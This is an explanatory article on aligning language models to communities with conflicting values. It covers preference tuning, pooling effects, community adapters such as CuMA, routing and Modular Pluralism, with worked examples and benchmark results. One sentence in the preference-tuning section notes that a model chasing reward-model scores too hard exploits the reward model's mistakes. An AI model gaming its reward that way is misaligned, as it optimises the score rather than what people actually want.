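# Selecting and mixing AI models tuned to communities with conflicting values

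## Why one aligned model cannot satisfy communities that disagree

AI alignment means making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of this work is tuning one model on the judgments of many people, which leaves open what the model should do when those people disagree. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to let doctors switch off her father's ventilator, now that they expect no recovery. In one hypothetical community, people believe that a life is not theirs to end, so treatment should continue for as long as it keeps him alive. In another, people believe that prolonging a death is cruel to the dying. Advice that one community finds faithful to its values would seem wrong to the other. A reply that avoids the question and suggests talking to the care team may offend nobody, but it doesn't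 give either community the advice it wants.

One proposal is for developers to keep several models, each tuned to one community's values, and select or mix them when a question arrives, instead of aiming for a single reply. One reason to do this is that disagreement between communities gets lost when developers tune a single model.

### How preference tuning works

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software draws one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A base model, which has had only its first training on huge amounts of text, continues the text it is given, whether or not the result answers a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that received the start of a sentence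 about the president in 2006. The model supplied the right name, then continued with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar.

Preference tuning turns such a model into an assistant in three steps. Developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers. Next they show people pairs of answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The usual formula linking scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

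P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices become as likely as possible. In the third step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty holds it near the reference model, the version from which this step started, since the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want and a model that chases its scores too hard ends up exploiting its mistakes. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, write down the model at which the whole procedure aims:

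probability of an answer ∝ (its probability under the reference model) × e^(score / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. When β is small, the scores influence the result more than the penalty does. Direct preference optimization, a popular method, uses the same formula but adjusts the language model directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model.

Developers now combine this procedure with other kinds of training. The newest kind Lambert describes rewards a model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. No program can check an answer to the ventilator question, so the model's answer still depends heavily on someone's preferences.

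### What pooling does to a disagreement

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of raters of whom 60% like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. A model tuned on their pooled ratings will favor directness, and the two formulas show how strongly. A score gap of about 0.41 reproduces the 60/40 split, but the gap would be the same if every rater were undecided and chose directness six times in ten. The score therefore cannot distinguish a divided population from a hesitant one. The third step then amplifies the preference for directness. If the reference model gave both answers equal probability and β were 0.1, the tuned model would give the direct answer about 98% of the time.

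*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes standard tuning as fitting the "average" human preference and treating variation between people as noise. Strictly, standard tuning does not reach even that average. Shirali and colleagues assume that raters fall into types, each with its own scores, and prove that a single model for all of them must target a weighted average of those scores, with equal weight per person the natural choice. Tuning on anonymous pairwise comparisons instead ranks answers by their Borda count, the share of comparisons an answer wins when a random rater compares it with the alternatives in the dataset. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also finds that existing methods seek the population's average but recover a biased version of it.

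An example from Shirali and colleagues shows the difference. In it, three equally common types of reader score summaries of three lengths. The last two rows follow from the example's numbers and the Bradley-Terry formula.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Comparisons won against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

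The medium summary narrowly comes first, even though it has the lowest average and nobody wants it much. Without the lukewarm type C, it clearly loses, so pooling can pick either the middle answer or the bigger camp's. The result can also depend on how the data happened to be collected. In another of their examples, a third answer goes from 2% to 4% of the alternatives that raters see, and the other two answers swap places even though nobody's opinion has changed.

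Now suppose the developer fixes all this, learns each rater's type and computes the true average. Short and long summaries tie, and if the reference model favors neither, the tuned model gives every reader each kind equally often. This is bad for both type A and type B readers even though the average is correct, because a model that treats every user alike cannot give A one thing and B another. In this sense, one aligned model cannot satisfy communities that disagree. Voting theory has more general impossibility results about reducing many preferences to one, and there is evidence that tuned models do erase group differences in practice.

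The argument is limited, first, because everyone should often get the same answer. The safe dose of morphine does not depend on the family's religion, and Shirali and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a shared standard of truth or safety can matter more than anyone's preference. Second, a single model can treat users differently if the prompt describes who is asking. Gârbacea thinks prompts can guide surface behavior but do not easily change the underlying reasoning. That is a judgment from a position paper, and it could prove wrong as models improve.

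### Keeping several models

A specialist model is a language model tuned to one set of preferences, which may be a community's or may be a single trait such as brevity. A specialist tuned on the texts or judgments of one community is a community model. Sorensen (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment*, a lecture at Stanford, describes community models as "representatives" that a system calls on at inference time, when a trained model answers a question. Such a system preserves Type A's taste for long summaries because it doesn't average that taste with other preferences. The difficulty is then deciding, at inference time, which model's words reach the user, and there are four ways to do this.

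One option is for a general model to send the question to the specialist models and write a reply based on their answers. Because the models exchange only text, any models can be used. However, the general model may leave a specialist's view out of the final reply. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (2025) also raises practical concerns about the cost of running several models and the spread of one model's errors into the final text.

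Routing is simpler. A router picks one specialist for each question or user, and that specialist writes the whole answer. The woman at the bedside would get only one community's advice, and the answer might not mention that other advice exists.

In switching, the models take turns within one answer. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) describes a small router that picks a specialist model for each token and adds its own correction to that specialist's probabilities. Its specialists differ in skills such as mathematics and coding. If the specialists differed in values instead, a switching system that optimizes a score (its target reward) would still need someone to decide whose preferences that score represents.

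Blending combines the models themselves, either by averaging their probabilities for the next token, which requires a shared vocabulary, or by averaging their internal parameters into one new model, which usually requires a shared architecture. Averaging probabilities often does not produce a compromise. Suppose that after the words "ask the doctors to", one community's model gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, but the software still has to draw one word at random, so the output is either one community's advice or the other's.

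*MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a software library of 26 methods for making models collaborate, groups the methods by what the models exchange: access alone, text, token probabilities or parameters. It puts routing and switching in the same group, but they are better kept separate for questions of value, because a routed answer comes from one community's model and a switched answer may come from several.

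### Three kinds of pluralism

None of these operations determines what the user should receive. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) applies all three to the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. Residents might want to expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep access as it is.

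Under Overton pluralism, the reply lays out all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A reply falls short if it omits a reasonable answer or includes an unreasonable one. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance.

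Steerable pluralism means that a model answers faithfully in line with a view, value or group that someone has specified. For example, if someone tells the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, it reasons from that priority to a recommendation. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a change in the output is weak evidence of this ability, since a model can respond to a group's name with a stereotype. The answer has to match what the specified view implies or what the group's members actually think.

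Distributional pluralism means giving answers in the same proportions as a population holds them. If half the residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the system gives each answer that often when asked many times. This suits a researcher piloting a survey, but it also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

A distributional system would be close to useless for the woman deciding about the ventilator, because it would give her one view drawn at random from the population. An Overton system would show her the range of views, and a steerable one would give her advice from a tradition she names. The aims can also conflict. If 2% of people hold a reasonable view, an Overton system should include it in every answer, but a distributional system should give it in only one answer out of fifty.

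Advice, routing and averaged probabilities correspond only loosely to Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism, respectively, because one mechanism can serve different aims, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. Overton pluralism may not need several models. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train a single small model to write Overton-pluralistic answers. The argument for separate models is therefore strongest where communities want different answers and each wants its own.

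### Whose judgments count

"Matching the population" is a vague aim until someone specifies which population. Wu and Bodhwani treat the choice of population as separate from the aim, and call the people whose judgments define success the human reference. It may be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as one age group. A national average and the average for people over seventy are different targets even when both come from the same survey.

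A model can match the views of a whole population and still misrepresent the groups within it. In one example, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but a model assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. It matches the overall 50/50 split but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. Evaluating the model on narrower groups exposes such errors, but each group has fewer respondents, so estimates of its members' views are less reliable.

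Communities don't fit this scheme well. A religious or online community may cross borders, and its members may have joined because they already agreed. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating such a group as an ordinary demographic category. Their central comparison includes work on communities only if it names the people it claims to represent and tests against their judgments. By that standard, a model tuned on a community's forum posts has learned how the people who post there write, but showing that it represents the members requires evidence from them.

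Fitting a model to one user, called personalization, is a different task from serving a community. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as a form of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as related to pluralism but distinct, because predicting one person's preferences does not show that a system covers a population's disagreements, and matching a population does not guarantee a good reply to anyone in it. The disagreement is partly about labels. Steering a model to a user's values is certainly steering, but it provides no evidence about a group. Gârbacea proposes aligning models to individuals, within safety limits that apply to everyone.

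The woman at the bedside may belong to the first community but disagree with it about ventilators. A faithful community model would give her the community's answer, while a good personal model would give her one that fits her own view. A system built from community models can represent each group's beliefs accurately and still fail her, because it also has to predict whether she shares her community's view.

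## How models are tuned to communities and matched to users

Developers tune a model to a community using a record that stands in for its members, such as their writings, their survey answers or their choices between model answers. The model is unlikely to represent the community better than that record does. Similarly, the system has to infer which model suits a user from a label, a statement or a few past choices.

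### What can stand in for a community

Text is the easiest record to get. Forum posts, newspapers and sermons cover subjects that surveys do not, and they give people's reasons as well as their conclusions. The six political community models in the next section were tuned on such text. However, a few active members may write most of a community's text. They also quote opponents, joke and exaggerate, so a model tuned on their posts may express a position that few members hold.

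A well-sampled survey includes people who never post online and shows how common each answer is. But someone who tells an interviewer that religion is very important in her life has not said whether she wants a chatbot to bring it up when she asks about grief. Asking people to compare model answers is closer to the task because it records how they react to the kind of text the system will produce. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, though, each choice depends on the question and the answers shown.

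A developer can also use an algorithm, instead of labels, to group people who make similar choices. This may reveal divisions that cut across nationality or religion. But the algorithm doesn't name the groups, and a group that helps predict choices may not match any community that its members would recognize.

### The views that comparisons leave out

Much of the work on conflicting preferences draws on two datasets in which people compared models' answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for the older one, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Each person first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. They then held six conversations with models: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to their values, and two about something people around them disagreed on. Up to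 four models from a pool of 21 replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". An anonymous identifier links each rating to the participant's survey answers.

The models date from late 2023, but the findings about people are still useful. In the American sample, participants who saw the best-liked model beside three others chose it only 45% of the time. Participants' backgrounds partly predicted what they talked about. Of the links tested between identity and topic, 11% were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. But in one cluster of near-identical messages, seven religious and seven irreligious participants had all asked whether God exists. When 100 white Americans picked the model instead of 100 representative Americans, the average result for the whole population looked at least as good, but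 non-white participants were worse off. All the participants were English-speaking online workers, and the sample leans white, Western and educated.

A comparison can only show which of the offered answers a person prefers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model that writes the candidate replies never produces a religious one, a religious participant has to choose between secular replies. The dataset then records her as preferring one of them, and a specialist model tuned on her choices would learn which secular reply she minds least.

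To find out how often this happens, the researchers had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests, including replies written to differ along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the second from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. Participants' preferences varied widely on both dimensions in every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, whose English replies fell almost entirely on the secular, self-expressive side. Only 41% of the human preference scores fell within the models' range.

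Drawing several answers from the same model barely widens the range of values. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers contained a traditional one, and 30% contained one that favored survival values. Making a model pick its tokens more randomly did not reliably widen the range. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four answers together that represent diverse values, the two figures rose to 60% and 53%.

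They then tested whether the candidate replies affect what a model can learn. Using requests from PRISM, they tuned models towards each end of the two dimensions. With ordinary candidates, including PRISM's original replies from 21 models, the tuned models beat the untuned ones about half the time. With deliberately varied candidates from a single model, the tuned models won around 70–90% of the time. The experiment shows that ordinary candidates vary too little for a model to learn from. It doesn't show that religious users would like the tuned model, because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, both chose the preferred answers and judged the results.

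The same team used varied candidate answers to collect the Community Alignment dataset. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see where they disagree. The median participant held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. Participants cannot choose a view that the model fails to produce even when asked for variety, so members of a community may need to write some of the candidate answers themselves.

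### Adapters make many specialists affordable

Tuning a full copy of a large model for every community would be expensive, and so would storing the copies. Low-rank adapters avoid most of this cost. A language model works largely by multiplying lists of numbers by big tables of numbers, called weight matrices. Ordinary tuning changes every entry in these tables. An adapter leaves a table W as it is and adds a correction, which is the product of two much thinner tables, A and B. If h is the list of numbers going in, then

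output = W h + B A h

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, so training adjusts only their 65,536 entries, 0.4% as many as W has. The correction can then act along only eight independent directions. A higher rank allows more directions but adds more entries to train.

A developer can then keep one base model in memory and swap adapters in and out. In *CUMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-64 adapter that was 0.37% of the size of its 8-billion-parameter base model. A hundred such adapters, one for each community, would together take up about 37% as much space as the base model.

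### Mean collapse and the CuMA router

The simplest way to use adapters would be to train one per community and choose one by the user's label. Sun and colleagues built a more flexible system, CuMA, to solve a problem they think arises when conflicting groups share parameters. After each training example, the program calculates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. An answer from someone who thinks children should learn obedience moves the parameters one way, and an answer from someone who prizes independence moves them back. The researchers argue that a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every input, then settles on a generic average that represents neither group. They call this mean collapse.

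They support the argument with a proof about bell curves. Suppose opinions lie along a line and two groups of equal size center on points six standard deviations apart. The single bell curve that fits them best peaks halfway between those points, where opinions are about 2% as common as at either group's center. But the proof assumes the model can produce only one bell curve. A real language model can give half its probability to each of two opposed answers and almost none to anything in between. It can also answer differently when the prompt describes a different person. The proof shows how collapse could happen, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

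CuMA freezes the base model and gives it eight adapters at each of the places it modifies. A small separate model turns a profile, such as that of a 55-year-old Buddhist living in Thailand, into a list of numbers. For each token, a router combines this list with the base model's current representation of the text and scores the eight adapters. The two with the highest scores take part:

output = W h + g₁ B₁ A₁ h + g₂ B₂ A₂ h

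The weights g₁ and g₂ are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, would give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Training adjusts only the adapters in use, so groups that the router sends to different adapters no longer affect the same adapter entries.

CuMA's router learns during training which adapters to use for whom, so nobody assigns an adapter to a community. When the researchers mapped which adapters it used for people from 65 countries, countries with similar values in the World Values Survey tended to cluster together. This makes CuMA harder to inspect than a set of named community models, because Thai Buddhists, for example, have no single adapter to examine and object to.

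Sun and colleagues tested CuMA on three datasets. On WorldValuesBench, which comes from the World Values Survey, the model predicts how a person with a given profile answered a question. On Community Alignment, it predicts which of four answers a person chose and also writes its own answers. On PRISM, it only writes answers. The table gives their results with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Distance measures how far the model's probabilities are from the distribution of people's answers, so lower is better. The win rate is how often GPT-4o picked an answer over the untuned model's. HydraLoRA, an earlier system, also has several adapters but routes by the text alone.

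| | World-Values-Bench accuracy | World-Values-Bench distance | Community Alignment accuracy | Community Alignment win rate | PRISM win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 31.7% | 0.385 | 31.2% | – | – |
| Untuned, profile in prompt | 34.9% | 0.286 | 32.8% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| One adapter, rank 64 | 40.1% | 0.270 | 38.5% | 65.5% | 62.2% |
| All parameters tuned | 45.5% | 0.223 | 49.5% | 68.5% | 65.2% |
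| HydraLoRA | 45.4% | 0.279 | 52.8% | 73.6% | 70.4% |
| CuMA, rank 8 | 49.0% | 0.198 | 55.4% | 76.5% | 75.5% |
| CuMA, rank 64 | 50.6% | 0.188 | 57.2% | 78.2% | 76.8% |

CuMA comes first in every column, as it did with a second base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The single adapter's Community Alignment accuracy is the same to two decimal places with both base models, which may be a copying error.

Removing the demographic profile from CuMA's router lowered its accuracy on WorldValuesBench from 50.6% to 47.1%. Demographic routing therefore accounts for most of CuMA's lead over tuning all the parameters, but only a third of its lead over a single adapter. The rest comes from having several adapters and choosing between them by content.

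The number of trained parameters explains less. Tuning all the parameters does worse, even though it adjusts far more of them. The eight adapters in the rank-8 version of CuMA together have as many parameters as the single rank-64 adapter, not counting CuMA's router, yet this version scores nine points higher. Raising CuMA's rank from 8 to 64 adds only 1.6 points.

The profile matters even more in the prompt than in the router. CuMA's prompts also describe the person, and replacing that description with a generic instruction, while still giving the router the profile, lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. The paper's table labels this test as the removal of semantic routing, although the test changed the prompt. A developer who can tune only one model would probably get a good part of the benefit by putting the profile in its prompt during training.

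It is less clear that CuMA does better because it prevents mean collapse. Its predictions are more decisive than those of the dense models, but a model that confidently stereotyped people would be decisive too. The way the router assigns adapters is better evidence. On math problems, where everyone should get the same answer, different demographic groups shared 76% of their adapters. On questions about values they shared 18%, somewhat less than the 25% expected if each group got two of the eight adapters at random. Blending all eight adapters for every input lowered accuracy to 48.1%, so keeping groups apart does seem to help, though only by a few points.

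The win rates call for more caution than the accuracy figures because GPT-4o judged which answer suited a person with the given profile and also supplied the reward when the models in the table were trained. Versions trained on people's recorded choices instead did nearly as well, with win rates of 77.5% on Community Alignment and 74.5% on PRISM, so using GPT-4o as both judge and source of the reward explains little of the lead. GPT-4o's judgments matched people's actual choices 83% of the time on Community Alignment and 90% on PRISM.

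Sun and colleagues also report that CuMA works for people unlike those in its training data. Its score fell by 2.5 points, while HydraLoRA's fell by nine. The test held out particular combinations of traits, such as an age, gender and level of education within a country. It did not hold out whole countries, so it does not show how CuMA would treat a community entirely new to it. CuMA's extra components also slow the model down. With rank-8 adapters, the first token took 125 milliseconds, compared with 46 for a single adapter, and generation speed fell by about a fifth.

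### Groups that an algorithm finds

CuMA requires information about who is asking, while other methods infer the groups from people's choices. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, assume that each person has an ideal answer and prefers answers closer to it. Their system learns a space in which to place answers, and describes each person's ideal as a mixture of a few shared prototypes. If only length mattered, the prototypes might be 50 words and 250 words. A reader who is three-quarters the first type and one-quarter the second would have an ideal of 100 words, and would choose a 90-word summary over a 200-word one. To serve a new reader, the system only has to estimate those fractions.

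This works well when the groups exist. In one test, the researchers added color filters to pairs of images so that two invented groups of users would prefer different ones. PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a single shared model. On real people's ratings of summaries, however, extra prototypes barely changed accuracy, which was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the team that collected the ratings, which gave raters strict criteria and kept those who agreed with its own judgments, leaving little disagreement in the data. This is plausible, but it also means that the test gives no evidence that real users form such groups.

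A later version of PAL has better results on summaries, again with groups that researchers had built in. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which a majority always prefers longer summaries and a minority always prefers shorter ones. With ten comparisons from each new reader, the system predicted 91.6% of their choices, compared with about 55% for a competing method. After twenty comparisons, its predictions were about as accurate for new readers as for those in the training data. Ten comparisons are enough to detect a preference about length because it affects every choice. Views about life support would take more comparisons to detect, since most choices have nothing to do with them.

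Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, combine inferred groups with a router. They train several reward models on pooled comparisons without telling the program who made which choice. A router then decides, from the prompt and a description of what the user wants, how much weight each reward model gets. To train it, the program raises the weight of reward models that predicted a user's choice and lowers the others:

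new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−prediction error / τ)

Here τ controls how fast the weights change. Suppose two reward models start with equal weight, and the user picks an answer that one model had given a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. If the error is the negative logarithm of that probability and τ is 1, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. After a second choice with the same probabilities, they become 0.94 and 0.06.

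On a dataset where each comparison comes with a criterion, such as clarity, humor or scientific rigor, the system predicted 82.2% of choices, against 65.9% for a single reward model and 78.4% for a mixture with fixed weights. Most of its lead over the single model disappeared when both were trained on a larger, general collection of about 700,000 comparisons. The system then scored 81.1% and the single model 80.0%. The criteria also describe qualities of an answer, and two people who both want clarity may still disagree about ventilators.

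Even with plenty of data, the true groups may be impossible to recover. As the 60/40 split over direct answers showed, one anonymous choice per person cannot reveal whether people disagree with each other or each person wavers. *MoPLEx* (2026) extends this point to rankings. When each ranking contains only a few answers, different mixtures of groups can produce the same data. Collecting several choices from each person helps to tell these cases apart. Suppose half of a population picks the direct answer 90% of the time and the other half picks it 30% of the time. Over two similar choices, 45% of people would pick the direct answer both times, compared with 36% if everyone picked it 60% of the time. This is one reason the 26 conversations per person in Community Alignment are valuable.

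### Routing by label, by stated values or by past choices

A group that the user declares is available before the first question, and the user can see and correct it. In CuMA it added 3.6 points of accuracy beyond what the prompt already provided. But each of the five countries that Zhang and colleagues surveyed had people with every combination of traditional or secular and survival or self-expression values, so knowing a user's nationality leaves much about their values uncertain. Users may also refuse, with good reason, to tell a company their religion or ethnicity.

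People's general statements about what they value predict their behavior poorly. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and agreement with their own values, and later asked what had mattered when they chose a favorite reply. The two sets of answers correlated only weakly. The researchers suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may have interfered. Shen and colleagues gave their router the specific criterion for each comparison, and it correctly predicted more choices than a fixed mixture did. The test favored the router, because the same criterion had determined which answer counted as preferred. Still, a statement about the present question is likely to be more useful than a general self-description.

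Matching users to models by their past choices doesn't require them to describe themselves, and it can reveal that someone differs from her group. It is of little use to a new user with an urgent question. Past choices can also mislead, since people click on things they do not endorse. A system that learns from these choices may infer a user's politics without her disclosing them, as the audits in the section on echo chambers show.

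These results all come from different tasks, so they cannot show which signal is best overall. For the woman at the bedside, the most useful signal would probably be her answer when asked directly what matters to her in her father's care.

### Whether a label produces a stereotype

The usual objection to demographic routing is the risk already noted for steering: told that a user is an elderly Catholic, a model may answer with a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani propose a check that compares the model's answers with the group's own:

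gain from the label = (distance from the group's answers without the label) − (distance with it)

Suppose 55% of a group supports a policy. The model gives support a probability of 50% without the group's label and 80% with it. The error grows from 5 points to 25, so the gain from the label is −20 points, even though the label clearly changed the model's prediction. One recommendation is to include questions on which groups barely differ, since a model that predicts a large difference there is stereotyping.

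The reply to the objection is that measured judgments can correct the stereotype. CuMA's results on WorldValuesBench are a partial test of this. An untuned model with the profile in its prompt can rely only on its own associations, and its distance from people's real answers was 0.286. Tuning all its parameters on survey answers reduced the distance to 0.223, and CuMA reduced it to 0.188, about a third lower than the untuned model's.

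But training on survey answers did not always help. HydraLoRA learned from the same answers and ended at 0.279, hardly better than the untuned model with a profile, even though its accuracy was ten points higher. Sun and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping, meaning that the model learned the most common answer for each kind of person but not how answers varied around it. A developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed. These averages also don't separate out the questions on which groups agree, where invented differences would be easiest to see.

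The evidence is weaker for open-ended answers. GPT-4o picked which answer better suited a profile, and it might pick a well-written stereotype. Five experts checked 100 of the comparisons and largely agreed with GPT-4o, but they were told to set aside their own preferences and check each answer against the culture's published scores for traditional and survival values. An answer that exaggerated how traditional a society is could pass this check.

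Accurate data about a group also cannot show what each member thinks. If 55% of people with a certain profile give the same answer to a question, a system that has only the profile can predict the answer correctly for at most 55% of them. CuMA, the best system in the table, was wrong about nearly half of the individual answers in WorldValuesBench. Better surveys would give it more accurate data about each group but would not remove this limit.

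## A general model that consults community models

A system that assigns each user to one community model depends on choosing the right one. It can postpone that choice by having all its community models comment on a question and giving the comments to a general model, which then answers. The general model can even be a commercial one that outsiders cannot retrain.

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind in *Modular Pluralism*, and later work still uses it as a point of comparison. They tested it on older models, such as Llama 2 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, and later tests contradict some of their findings.

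### Six commentators

The researchers tuned six copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with low-rank adapters. Three copies learned from news, one each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources, and the other three learned from social media with the same leanings. Training only taught each copy to continue its community's texts, so nobody had to rate any answers. For each question, every community model writes a comment. How the general model uses these comments depends on which kind of pluralism the developer wants.

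For an Overton answer, the general model receives the question and all six comments and writes one reply that draws on them. For a steerable answer, someone names an attribute, such as a value or a demographic group. The general model picks the comment that best reflects that attribute and uses it to write the answer.

For a distributional answer, the general model answers a multiple-choice question six times, each time after reading a different comment. The system then averages the results:

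d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₆d₆

Here dᵢ is the list of probabilities the general model gives the options after reading comment i, and the weights w add up to one. Suppose the model gives "support" a probability of 0.9 after reading each of four comments and 0.1 after reading each of the other two. With equal weights, the average is 0.63, which isn't close to any of the six probabilities. The experiments used equal weights, but the weights could instead follow each community's share of the population. This average is a linear mixture, which voting theory also studies as a way of combining votes.

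The general model can add views that none of the community models expressed. In one of the paper's examples, the models were asked about putting an injured animal out of its misery. All six community models accepted killing an animal that was suffering and could not recover, though some wanted a vet or the owner to decide. The general model then added the objection that every living creature has a right to live and people should not decide when its life ends. The first community in the ventilator example holds a similar belief, but here the objection came from the general model.

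Feng, Sorensen and colleagues measured how often this happens, using a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another. On average, only 51% of comments were recognizably reflected in the final reply, and 34% of the reply's sentences did not come from any comment. Comments from the social media models were reflected more often than those from the news models (58% versus 45%). They found no significant bias for or against either political side.

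### The 2024 results

The experiments compared the full method with three simpler ones. The first was the general model alone, and the second added an instruction to reflect diverse values. In the third, which the researchers call a mixture of experts, the general model read a description of each community model, chose one, and saw only that model's comment.

Two of the six tasks tested Overton pluralism on situations from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists values relevant to each situation. For example, it lists free speech for the question of taking down the online forum 4chan. In one task, a program measured what share of the listed values each reply expressed. In the other, five people and GPT-4 compared pairs of replies.

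Two more tasks tested steering. In one, a model had to judge whether a given value supports a situation, opposes it, or could do either. In the other, it had to predict the most common answer an American demographic group gave to questions from OpinionQA, a collection of US surveys.

The last two tasks tested how closely the model's distribution over answers matched a target. For GlobalOpinionQA, the target was how people in a given country had answered a poll. For MoralChoice, a set of moral dilemmas, the target was full confidence in the better action in clear cases and an even split in ambiguous ones.

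The table gives results for general models that had already been through preference tuning. As before, a lower distance is better.

| | OpinionQA accuracy, Llama-2-13B | OpinionQA accuracy, ChatGPT | Judging values, Llama-2-13B | Judging values, ChatGPT | Distance from national polls, Llama-2-13B | Distance from national polls, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 44.8% | 53.1% | 21.0% | 60.0% | 0.322 | 0.435 |
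| Added instructions | 45.6% | 48.9% | 27.9% | 65.9% | 0.337 | 0.390 |
| Routed to one community model | 40.3% | 46.0% | 35.0% | 45.5% | 0.352 | 0.418 |
| Full method | 50.8% | 56.4% | 52.2% | 73.0% | 0.286 | 0.316 |

The full method came first everywhere in this table, but its largest gain is partly due to the unaided model barely doing the task. Without help, Llama-2-13B scored 33.0% on judging values when each of the three possible answers counts equally, about what a model gets by always giving the same answer.

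Overton results depended on the general model. With the full method, the share of listed values that the replies covered rose from 17% to 29% for Llama-2-13B and from 19% to 36% for Llama-2-70B. It fell from 17% to 15% for Llama-2-7B, perhaps because a weak model has trouble summarizing six comments. With ChatGPT as the general model, people chose the full method over added instructions by 45.8 percentage points, and GPT-4 chose it by 16.5.

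On MoralChoice, the full method was 16% closer to the target, on average, than the best alternative. Preference tuning exaggerates a model's leanings, as the 60/40 example showed, and averaging six answers corrects this whenever the comments shift the model's answers in different directions. However, the researchers set the target for every ambiguous case at an even split without measuring what people think. Almost anything that makes an overconfident model less certain would improve its score on those cases.

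The gains also reflect where the community models came from. On OpinionQA, the gains were largest for groups defined by political party. On GlobalOpinionQA, distance fell by 26% for the United States but by only 9% for Nigeria.

### Choosing before or after reading

With both general models, choosing a comment after reading all six beat routing by about ten points on OpinionQA. Routing did worse than using no comment, so an unsuitable comment seems to hurt performance.

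The likely reason is that a router chooses between models using only their descriptions. It is hard to tell from "centrist social media" what that model will write about organ donation. Descriptions are also useless when no community model fits the request. None of the six represents Catholics or people on low incomes, but one might happen to write something that suits such a group. A general model given the comments can find it.

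If this explanation were right, reading first would help least for political parties, which the descriptions do cover. ChatGPT's results fit this prediction, with reading first gaining 8 points over routing for party, 11 for religion and 15 for sex. But with Llama-2-13B, it gained 16 points for party and only 8 each for religion and sex.

The comparison may also have been unfair. According to the paper, the prompts for the full method and the version with added instructions included a line stating which group the general model belonged to, but the paper mentions no such line for the routed version. If the line was missing, the routed version had to predict a group's answers without being told which group, and the timing of the choice would explain only part of the gap. The version with added instructions would then be the fairer comparison. The full method beat it by 7.5 points for ChatGPT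 and 5.2 for Llama-2-13B.

Reading first also takes more computation. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues estimate that six 7-billion-parameter models add about 10% to the computation of a 405-billion-parameter general model, and that steering needs only one of them, which would add 1.7%. The lower figure fits routing better, since the full method needs all six comments before it can choose. The estimate also leaves out extra work by the general model, which has to answer six times when the system averages.

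### Adding a missing community

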